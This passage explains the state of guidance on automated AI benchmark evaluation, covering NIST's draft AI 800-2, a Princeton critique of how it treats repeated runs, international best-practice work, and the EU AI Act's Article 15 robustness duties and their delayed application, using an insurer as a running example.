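The US agency NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark testing, called NIST AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published on January 30, 2026, NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31. The draft covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST intends it for technical staff at companies that develop, deploy or test AI, and hopes it will also inform procurement.

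According to researchers at Princeton University, the draft discusses sensitivity to the prompt and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for variation due to format. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims, and it lists measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice. But it treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reliability to be an objective in its own right. An insurer that followed the draft could still run the model once on each insurance claim and report an average, as long as it disclosed that it had done so.

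As of late November 2026, NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version of its AI 800-2 draft. The center responsible for the draft has since changed its name. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the center's latest draft, which belongs to a differently numbered series. The final version of AI 800-2 may therefore appear under another number.

International guidance is no more binding. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of government institutes from ten members, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, completed its first document on best practice in July 2026. The network's guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results, the two things the insurer most needs to know.

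Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. A diagnosis that changes when two disease names swap places in the list of answer options seems to be such an inconsistency, but the article doesn't mention option order, define a flip rate or set a numerical threshold for any of these requirements.

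These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The list includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention checking photographs of damaged cars, so Article 15 probably won't require the insurer in the example to run these tests.
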